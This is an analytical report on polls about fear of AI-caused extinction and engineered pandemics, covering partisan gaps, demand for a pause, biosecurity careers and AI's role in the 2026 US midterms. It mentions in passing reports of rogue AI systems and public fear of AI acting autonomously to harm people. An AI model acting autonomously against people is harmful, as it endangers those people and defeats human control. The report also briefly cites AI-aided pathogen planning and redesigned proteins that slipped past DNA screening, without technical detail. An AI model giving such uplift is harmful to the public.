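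The concern about AI is still meaningful. The shares ranged from 25% for aliens to 66% for nuclear weapons, so most respondents were not agreeing with everything. AI came fifth with 46%, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Some of that 46% may merely have been going along with the question, but many more people were concerned about AI than about aliens.

YouGov also tested whether earlier questions had made people more concerned. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether developers should pause, mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about the end of the human race. After complaints, YouGov polled 1,000 people without the earlier questions and let them say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did. In the first poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned,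 compared with 18% and 28% in the second. The earlier questions therefore seem to have had very little effect.

#### Who answers, and who pays

Most of these pollsters recruit people online. YouGov draws on a panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, then weights the results to match the population on age, education, past votes and other traits. Weighting can miss other differences, such as how often people use AI. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If people who take online surveys use AI more than others of the same age and education, the results will overstate concern.

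The Observatory's surveys are more exposed to this problem because their participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific participants may well have heard more about AI than most Americans. Rethink Priorities lists weighting among the ways its own survey improved on the earlier ones.

Several of the organisations asking about extinction also want people to take it seriously. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that half thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes the statement much easier to accept, as it would for aircraft or medicines. The Observatory also has a cause, but it asks an open question that doesn't hint at its interest in AI. It counts "robots" and "computers" as answers about AI, but not "technology".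 As long as it applies the same rule each time, this choice affects the measured level of concern more than the trend.

### What has changed since 2022

The safest way to measure change is to repeat the same question. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Concern did not rise between April and November 2023. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 46% were concerned in April and 43% in November, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

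YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The overall share of people concerned must also have risen, unless concern fell among moderates or the groups changed greatly in size.

The comparison does not show when liberals changed their minds or whether the change will last. Within days of each other in September, a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American companies to slow down together. People polled then may have been at their most alarmed.

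The Observatory's series began earlier and has risen every time:

| Survey | Named AI | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| Latest, 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

The margins of error are calculated from the sample size of 300 and assume that Prolific's users are a random sample of Americans, which they are not. Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain the whole increase. Allowing for sampling error in both surveys, the rise from 7% to 34% could be between about 21 and 33 points. The changes from one survey to the next are much less certain. The latest rise, from 24% to 34%, could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17, and the change between 2023 and 2024 could easily be zero.

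Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the Observatory, called the method rough because some participants did not take the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves. He therefore put little weight on the 24% figure and more on the trend, concluding that awareness was "robustly rising". That conclusion seems fair, because careless answers probably affected every survey to a similar degree. He also thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

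#### Can anyone extend the curve?

In its latest report, the Observatory cautiously suggests that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's release. Five surveys of about 300 people are too few to settle this or to show what kind of curve the results follow, so they are a poor basis for extrapolation.

Three simple curves fit the results about equally well. A straight line adds the same number of percentage points every year. An exponential curve multiplies the share by the same factor every year. A logistic curve rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50%, and levels off as it approaches 100%. In the formulas below, t is the number of years since December 2022, and the latest survey counts as autumn 2026.

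| Curve | Share naming AI, in % | Forecast for autumn 2027 | Forecast for autumn 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.7 + 6.3t | 38% | 44% |
| Logistic | 100 / (1 + e^(2.37 − 0.44t)) | 43% | 54% |
| Exponential | 8.7 × e^(0.357t) | 48% | 69% |

Each curve passes within three points of all five results, well inside the margin of error for most of them, but their forecasts for autumn 2028 are 25 points apart. The exponential curve would pass 100% before the end of 2029, so growth must slow at some point even if that curve fits the past well. Another survey of 300 people in 2027 might distinguish the straight line from the exponential curve, but probably could not distinguish the logistic curve from either.

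A larger problem is that all three curves assume that whatever raised awareness will continue. People learn about AI from events and news, which do not come at a steady rate. The Observatory thinks the latest increase may have come from faster progress in AI and a summer of reports about rogue systems. A quiet year could lower the figure, and a serious accident could raise it far above any of the forecasts.

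### Liberals and conservatives

Until recently, fear of AI did not divide Americans much by party. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked Americans about 16 possible worries about AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the personal characteristics in its statistical model, including politics, sex and religious outlook, together explained only 8% of the variation in how worried people were.

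Responses to YouGov's repeated question show that a gap has opened between liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction from AI. In 2023 conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to be concerned, and by September 2026 they were 17 points less likely. The gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' level of concern stayed the same.

Other polls from the same month found partisan gaps of different sizes. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. That question could cover lost jobs or surveillance as well as extinction. Politico's poll, which was specifically about the destruction of humanity, found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing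 at least a moderate risk. The two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

A clear majority of Trump's voters thought AI might destroy humanity, even though Trump has dismissed such warnings. This is encouraging for campaigners who want support from both parties, but the most recent increase in concern does not seem to have extended to conservatives. In message tests by the research firm Engagious (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, which may partly explain the difference.

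Questions that limit the number of answers can make conservatives appear more worried than liberals about AI. On YouGov's list in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. In groups of that size the difference could be chance, but it may also reflect the other options on the list. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change (56% to 12%), which left Republicans more room for other answers. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in Britain, where supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often and were much less likely to name climate change. It suggested the same explanation and cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

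### What people fear and what they want done

Some people who fear for humanity's survival worry about people misusing AI rather than a superintelligence that escapes control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

Quinnipiac made people choose between misuse and autonomous AI, and many of those who chose misuse may fear both, so the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI could be more than a third. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published less than two weeks earlier, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. People who chose misuse may also have an equally severe outcome in mind, since a terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen. But the answer still matters to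 organisations whose main message is that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, because many people find it easier to imagine a dangerous person with a powerful tool.

#### Stop, slow down or continue

More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until it was possible to evaluate their safety. CBS News found the same preference.

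In Politico's poll, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Support for a pause seems stronger in this poll, but respondents could not choose to slow down, and some of those who backed a pause would probably have preferred that. The parties differed here too. Landymore reports that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, while 28% and 40% respectively wanted development to continue.

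The answer options in a survey question seem to matter more than the arguments that accompany them. In April 2023 YouGov asked people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and 60% when it also included their critics' reply. This may discourage campaigners who think the public would demand a halt if it heard the right argument, though a sentence in a survey is a very weak form of persuasion.

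Milder measures are far more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. These majorities are too large to consist only of people who fear extinction. Engagious found that respondents supported six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Legislators can therefore find plenty of support for regulating AI without mentioning extinction, and campaigners cannot cite that support as evidence that the public fears it.

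If Quinnipiac's figures are right, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race, which demand a pause, speak for a large minority of Americans. To claim a majority, they would need to persuade many of those who want to slow AI down rather than stop it. Some of these people might accept a pause as a way of slowing down, while others might be satisfied with safety tests that leave the race between the companies largely unchanged.

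### Outside the United States

Far fewer pollsters have asked about extinction outside the United States, and hardly any have repeated a question. The available figures suggest that Americans were not unusually fearful when the Observatory began its surveys. In response to its open question, about 11% of Dutch respondents and 7% of Americans named AI. When given a list, about 17% of Britons picked AI in 2023, as did 16% of Americans in 2025.

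In 2024, fear of extinction from AI may have been more common among Americans than Britons. The Observatory recorded 15% in the United States in April, and Rethink Priorities recorded 9% in Britain a few months later. But the wording differed slightly, and only the British result was weighted to match the population, so the difference may be due more to the surveys than to the countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in more general worry in September 2026. This does not show that British fear of extinction has grown, as it has among American liberals, because people can worry about AI's impact without thinking it will kill them.

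The broadest international evidence is about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used people's preferences between proposals to estimate how much each feature mattered.

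People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, a gap roughly four times as large as those for the proposals' other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China the result pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In the seven countries combined, left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences, but people with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than other respondents.

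None of the proposals concerned extinction, and someone who wants safe AI in the workplace may be thinking about layoffs. The study is more informative about the kind of agreement that PauseAI wants. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Supporters of a treaty to pause the most advanced AI therefore have the most persuading to do in the United States and China, and the treaty would depend heavily on both.

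## How far concern about engineered pathogens has spread

Pollsters have asked about extinction from AI in many ways, but they rarely ask about engineered pathogens. Most polls list "a pandemic" as an answer, which covers natural influenza as well as a biological weapon. Others ask about laboratory accidents or terrorist attacks, either of which could kill many people without coming close to ending civilisation. A person can have one of these fears without the others, and the evidence for each differs.

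### Pandemics of any kind

COVID-19 did surprisingly little to make people think that a disease could wipe out humanity. When YouGov asked Britons about the most likely causes of extinction, 27% chose a pandemic in 2016 and 30% in January 2022, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), a report on Rethink Priorities' open-question survey, gives two later British figures. YouGov polled Americans in August 2025 and repeated the question a month later in *The Rapture* (2025), a poll on religious beliefs about the end of the world.

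| Date | Country | Question | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Britain | List of causes | 27% |
| January 2022 | Britain | List of causes | 30% |
| 2023 | Britain | List of causes | 29% |
| July–August 2024 | Britain | Open question | 37% |
| August 2025 | United States | List of causes | 26% |
| September 2025 | United States | List of causes | 26% |

The open question produced a higher figure at least partly because nearly everyone gave three answers. In both American polls, more people chose a pandemic than chose AI, the choice of 16% in August and 12% in September.

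Opinion on what could cause human extinction can change quickly. YouGov found that within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons who chose nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while the shares choosing other causes hardly changed. COVID-19 may have caused a similar jump that had faded by 2022, which the British comparison would have missed because it skips the first year of the pandemic. International polls on more general threats are consistent with this. In the surveys that Ipsos (2025) has run since 2016, a major epidemic topped the list of threats only in 2020. The *Munich Security Index* later recorded falls in the perceived risk of both COVID-19 and a future pandemic.

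Few people now treat pandemics as an urgent political issue. Research!America's *America Speaks!* (2026) asked 1,007 American adults in January to choose the three most serious issues facing the country. About 2% chose new pandemic threats, which came last. But when asked directly, 55% said the Trump administration and Congress were not doing enough to prepare for the next pandemic, and 24% said they were.

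### Laboratory accidents and bioterrorism

Many Americans believe that a laboratory has already caused a pandemic, though the origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. In YouGov polls, the share who thought the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory rose from 49% in May 2020 to 58% a year later. By March 2023 it was 66%, with 53% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans holding that view.

A virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having altered it, so these figures don't measure belief in an engineered pandemic. A more detailed question in 2021 came closer to measuring it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Most now believe China made virus* (2021), 24% of Americans thought someone had created the virus in a laboratory and released it on purpose, and another 18% thought it was man-made but had escaped by accident. If these figures are right, about four in ten believed they were living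 through a man-made pandemic. They may not have concluded that the next one could end civilisation, since they had seen civilisation survive COVID-19.

Bioterrorism worries people about as much as several other security threats. Lucas (2026), in *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*, reports a March 2026 survey of 800 American voters in which 29% were extremely concerned about a biological attack, compared with 37% for terrorism in general, 35% for the spread of nuclear weapons and 34% for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Only 9% thought the country was extremely prepared for a biological threat, and about a third thought it was not prepared at all.

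Support for spending more on preparedness was broad but not very strong. In the survey, 86% of respondents favoured more federal investment, but only 41% strongly favoured it, and 52% thought it should be a high or top priority. Defend Forgotten America, an advocacy group for rural areas and small cities that wants the government to act on such threats, commissioned the poll. It also took place during a conflict with Iran, when some Americans feared attacks by sleeper cells, so concern may have been unusually high.

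Other polls group biological attacks with many other dangers, so they provide little evidence about concern over biology in particular. Across 30 countries, Ipsos found that 72% thought a nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world was a real threat within a year. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the Bullfinch Group asked Americans whether people could soon use AI dangerously, "for instance" to develop any of four types of weapon or to blackmail users. The 63% who said yes could include people who were thinking of blackmail and not of biological weapons.

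### A pathogen that could end civilisation

There is little direct evidence about the most extreme fear. Elsey and Moss gave man-made pandemics a separate category, for answers that mentioned human experiments or bioterrorism. The leading answers were climate change, weapons of mass destruction and war, pandemics in general, and cosmic events such as asteroids. The share for cosmic events was 25%, so the share for man-made pandemics was presumably lower.

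Even an exact figure would understate concern about engineered pathogens, because of how the researchers sorted the answers. Someone who meant an engineered virus but wrote only "a virus" would count under ordinary pandemics. Someone who wrote "biological weapons" might count under weapons of mass destruction, along with nuclear war. Only people who said where the disease came from would count under man-made pandemics, and the question did not prompt them to do so.

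*Existential Risks*, a small University of York study, asked 150 people to rank a list of dangers by how worrying they were, with natural and engineered pandemics listed separately. Natural pandemics had an average rank of 5.15 and engineered ones 5.47, where a lower number means more worry. Natural pandemics also ranked higher when people ranked the dangers by importance, and the gap was wider, at 4.94 and 5.73.

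The researchers compared these rankings with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Ord therefore thinks engineered pandemics are over 300 times more likely to cause such a catastrophe, while the participants found them slightly less worrying than natural ones. Ord's figures are one person's judgement and can't be checked, and 150 participants cannot represent a country. But the difference is so large that it would probably remain even if Ord were wrong by a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours wondered in 2023 whether the public knew that engineered pandemics seem especially dangerous compared with natural ones, and this evidence suggests that many people don't.

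Biological weapons also seem to be uncommon in everyday complaints about AI. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking survey for which researchers searched the internet for worries about AI and added some they had heard from other people. Their final list includes low-quality AI content, romantic relationships with AI, armed drones and the suffering of AI systems, but not bioweapons. The researchers chose the topics themselves, so the list is only weak evidence of what the public talks about.

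### Specialists and officials

Specialists are much more alarmed about how AI could help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, published in July 2026 by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, adds AI to the commission's list of technology priorities for biodefence. The commission, whose members include former politicians and senior officials, cites trials of "uplift", the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system's help. In these trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a leading AI model. Someone would still have to do the laboratory work, but planning is one of the obstacles to acquiring a weapon.

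The commission also worries about companies that make DNA to order. These companies compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and refuse or investigate suspicious ones. In 2025 researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked different but the proteins were still expected to work. Most commercial screening software missed them, and the researchers then helped to improve it. A more basic gap remains. *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), points out that a new American screening policy covers only scientists with federal grants, and that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else.

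Interest in these dangers extends well beyond the effective altruism movement. In *A New National Purpose*, a joint paper on biosecurity, the former British prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague present biosecurity as a foundation for economic growth (Blair and Hague, 2025). O'Prey, Teran and Yassif (2025) open their report on an NTI tabletop exercise by warning that competition over AI must not become "a race to the bottom on safety and security". Sam Altman of OpenAI signed an open letter in June 2026 that called for mandatory screening of DNA orders.

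Officials can be alarmed about engineered pathogens without fearing extinction. The Bipartisan Commission wants to defend the United States against all biological threats and does not predict that one will end civilisation. An attack that killed 10,000 people would justify most of its recommendations. Many more specialists may therefore want better screening than share Ord's view.

The public is more hopeful about AI's effect on this problem. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They expected AI to have a more positive effect on "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" than on any other area in the survey. The phrase covers both defence against engineered diseases and help in the next natural outbreak, and most people probably thought of natural outbreaks. Their hope has some basis, since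 the commission also expects AI to speed up vaccine design and detect outbreaks earlier, but its members give the danger much more weight.

### Why the public is less worried

The best explanation is that people think of disease as a problem for doctors and health agencies. COVID-19 made Britons keener on preparation but not much more likely to expect extinction. Between 2016 and 2022, support for government contingency plans for a pandemic rose by 11 points to 84%, while the share who named a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction rose by only three points. The 84% should be read with caution, because 72% also wanted plans for the bees dying out. But the gap between the two increases suggests that people learned to see a pandemic as a recurring emergency that governments should handle better, rather than as a threat to the species.

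Political affiliation probably matters too, at least in the United States. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 35% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans chose a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction. Respondents could choose up to three causes, but this limit cannot explain the gap, because Democrats were more likely to choose climate change, which should have made them less likely to choose a pandemic.

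Republicans were also more likely to believe that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. This makes it harder to campaign against engineered pathogens, because the people who most readily believe that scientists can cause a pandemic are less inclined to worry about pandemics or to think one could end humanity. Research!America found that 45% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats thought the government was doing enough to prepare, though some respondents may have been judging Donald Trump rather than preparedness.

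Distrust of officials is common among voters in both American parties. According to Rasmussen Reports, 78% of Republican voters and 53% of Democratic voters thought it at least somewhat likely that American officials had helped to cover up China's role in the pandemic. Rascius (2025) reports in *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?* that the White House launched a website in 2025 naming a Chinese laboratory as the true origin of COVID-19, and that Chinese officials replied that the virus could have come from the United States. A warning about laboratories can now sound like taking a side in that dispute. But American politics cannot explain why the British figure hardly moved.

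Specialists have also been reluctant to explain the danger in detail, because a biologist who explained exactly how to make a virus deadlier might help somebody do it. Campaigners can describe a runaway superintelligence vividly without that risk, since nobody can build one from the description. The specialists' caution could have kept the most persuasive arguments out of public view, but it is probably a smaller part of the explanation. People can understand that someone could make a disease worse without knowing the technical details, and the Bipartisan Commission discussed weaknesses in screening without publishing instructions for making a pathogen. Novels and films have also depicted man-made plagues for decades.

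### How people enter biosecurity

In 2010, people could work on biosecurity through several ordinary professions, while AI safety had almost none. Epidemiologists and doctors come to biosecurity from public health, where they already track and plan for outbreaks. Military and intelligence specialists come from work on foreign weapons programmes or protecting troops. These professions are much older than effective altruism and train far more people than any movement organisation could.

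Life scientists sometimes become concerned about engineered pathogens without a recruiter having to persuade them, because they see how others could misuse their own research. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is one example. He first proposed using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to spread altered genes through wild populations, and later helped to found SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders for free.

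The professional routes, however, mostly prepare people for smaller and more likely outbreaks. According to *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, the most extreme risks remain largely outside mainstream public health. A graduate may spend a career on seasonal influenza or hospital infections, which is valuable work but may do little against a pathogen designed to evade vaccines. Think Global Health similarly complains that global health specialists are largely absent from the meetings where others decide the future of biosecurity.

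Government jobs in the field have also become less secure. The White House's proposed 2026 budget would have cut $18 billion from the National Institutes of Health and $3.6 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress spared most science and research agencies from the worst of the cuts, but Research!America expected another fight over the 2027 budget. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants are growing, but the proposed cut to the National Institutes of Health alone was over a hundred times what the foundation gave to biosecurity in the first part of 2026. Most of the agency's money, however, goes to other kinds of medical research.

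Fellowships connect people from these separate professions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security runs one for promising early-career people from fields such as science, medicine, government and defence. NTI has run an annual biosecurity writing competition for students and young professionals, with a chance for winners to attend international meetings. Many fellows already work on related problems before they apply, so the programmes may do more to improve their knowledge and contacts than to bring them into the field. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show how much the programmes help.

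Effective altruism groups offer another route, through student groups, conferences and BlueDot Impact's biosecurity course. They especially direct people towards work on the worst possible outbreaks. A medical student who had planned to work on malaria might change her specialty after hearing the argument about engineered pathogens. It is unclear how often this happens, and the movement's focus on AI can also draw people away from biosecurity.

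The professional and movement routes partly overlap. Coefficient Giving granted $16 million to the Johns Hopkins centre in 2017 and has also funded NTI's biological work. The movement may therefore partly fund the job of a researcher who has never attended an effective altruism meeting. Counting only the people who came through the movement's groups would understate its influence, though some of these institutions might have found other donors.

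### Do organisations matter more when the public is less worried?

A person who is already frightened of AI may look for a course without encouragement, but few people are likely to become worried about engineered pathogens and look for a job in DNA screening on their own. An organisation that reaches a hundred biology students may therefore change more careers than one that reaches a hundred people already reading about superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AI may have been right for AI but still have left a larger gap in biosecurity.

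One objection is that weak public concern does not mean that a field lacks recruits. Biosecurity can draw on thousands of epidemiologists, virologists and defence specialists, some of whom would work on engineered pathogens if a government or foundation offered them a job. If jobs are scarce, a grant would do more good than another student group, but a small fellowship or a well-chosen talk could be very valuable if too few people in those professions think about the very worst cases.

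The case for mass campaigning is weaker for engineered pathogens than for AI. Most voters already favour spending more on preparedness, and the main proposals, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders, would not require halting one of the world's richest industries. Some public pressure could still help, because legislators might neglect these proposals when so few voters consider the issue urgent. But a campaign that drew wide attention to engineered pandemics would also reach the few people who might want to cause one. Organisations can largely avoid that danger by directly approaching biologists, doctors and legislators, who are also the people best placed to act.

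## Whether concern changes votes and brings people to act

Telling a pollster that AI will probably end humanity takes less effort than voting for a candidate because of that belief, joining a march or changing careers. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI in their top two.

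These figures imply that about 7% of voters who expected AI to end humanity made AI a top issue (about 2% of all voters), compared with about 5% of other voters. Rounding could widen or remove that small gap, so this expectation seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

### Where AI ranked in the midterms

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre, asked Americans in October 2026 which issues were among the most important to their vote in the 3 November congressional elections. AI was among them for 35%, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In the same poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws one of its highest priorities, while eight in ten wanted it to prioritise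 lowering the cost of living to that degree (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026).

*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's October list of issues that matter to voters. Gallup also asked about the construction of data centres, which house the computers AI companies need, and 30% of registered voters called it extremely important to their vote. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50% each for the economy and health care, apparently from the same survey.

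After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI had driven 1% of votes, the lowest figure for any issue in its poll. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes the event where Cygnal's founder announced the result. By contrast, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though more people said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

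| Poll in 2026 | What voters chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI, 1% |
| The Argument, May–June | Their top two issues | AI, 6% |
| Gallup, October | Issues extremely important to their vote | Data-centre construction, 30% |
| AP-NORC, October | Issues among the most important to their vote | AI, 35% |
| AP-NORC, October | Highest priorities for Congress | New AI laws, about 40% |
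| Poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks | Crucial or major factors in their vote | AI and data centres, 56% |

The 1% and 56% figures could both be right, because more voters pick AI when they can name many issues than when they have to choose. AI may have been one of several considerations for more than half of voters and the main one for hardly any.

The AP Voter Poll, the largest survey of the 2026 midterms, covered about 80,000 people, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy. EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) reports that about one in ten named immigration and about one in ten named health care. That article does not mention AI, which may not have been one of the options.

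Commentators drew opposite conclusions about the election. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that most voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) argues that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem voters could see. Lundry's account fits more of the evidence, because a voter can call several issues a major factor, and AI ranked low whenever people had to choose only one or two.

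None of these results isolates fear of extinction, since a voter who called AI important might have been thinking about her job or her electricity bill. A survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette came closer. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed opposed companies building superintelligent AI. It also reports that 61%, including some of the same voters, thought people would keep little or no control over such a system. Neither figure shows that anyone planned to vote on the issue.

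### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres are the one AI issue on which many Americans could vote directly. By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on 3 November, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Mills, using a different count, reports 40 out of 41. In Lundry's data, the restrictive side's median share of the vote was about 77%. Its share averaged 76% when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% when it did not.

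Those measures attracted only about 260,000 votes in total, in places where the issue was already important enough to reach the ballot. But national polls suggest much wider hostility. Quinnipiac found in September that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor at the event Mills describes, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the restrictions.

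Some of this hostility is about AI itself. Cygnal's founder heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they would be used for surveillance. Others worried about water and electricity. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports growing concern about AI's effects on the environment, but extinction does not come up in these accounts.

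Even strong opposition to data centres did not necessarily change how people voted for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed one in their community backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Concern about existential risk, a danger they have never seen, is therefore unlikely to make them switch parties either.

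### Races where AI was an issue

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won after running advertisements that called the Republican senator "Data Center Darline". The senator had received $4.5 million from the AI industry, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the industry's political committees lost. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with platforms that took a hard line on data centres.

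These victories are hard to interpret because Democrats did well generally that year. They won control of Congress, and about four in ten voters said they had voted to oppose Donald Trump. Andrews and Brown also campaigned on the cost of living and corruption, so data centres may have won them votes mainly as an example of both. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had become more sceptical of data centres before the election but still lost.

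Newsweek rated members of Congress on how strongly they favoured AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". This means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 13 in 15, supporting AI made no difference. It may well have been high, since Republicans in Congress lean towards supporting data centres on average.

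Other claims of influence have similar problems. Tomorrow Together, a political committee that backs candidates who support regulating AI and data centres, won all six races where it spent money, but it could choose its races, and many Democrats won that night. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, from a poll released by the campaign group Climate Power, but this does not show how many votes the issue changed. Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. They would have had reason to claim a victory, which makes their caution somewhat more credible. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, is more confident that opposition to data centres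 helped shape important races.

A better test would check whether places where companies planned data centres swung further towards the Democrats than similar places without such plans. Even a large difference would only show the effect of data centres. Nobody could use these races to estimate how many votes fear of extinction changed, because hardly any candidate made it a central issue.

### Why people believe it and vote on something else

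One explanation is that extinction from AI is remote from daily life. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical until people feel AI's effects themselves. Voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI. Voters may also think the danger is far off in time, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 300 years can sensibly vote on more immediate concerns, such as grocery prices.

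Voters also had little opportunity to act on the belief. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress differed clearly on data centres but held similar average views on AI safety. A voter who feared extinction could therefore learn little from a candidate's party about what the candidate would do. In September, Wilkins (2026) complained in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that neither party would take advantage of voters' mistrust of AI companies. Democrats and their allies then spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, drawing on some of that mistrust but not on fear of extinction.

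Voters had other pressing concerns in 2026, when the country was at war and most of them were worried about prices. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election, 48% of registered voters called the cost of living the top issue for their vote (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). People can have only one top issue, and it is reasonable for a family that cannot pay this month's rent to put that first.

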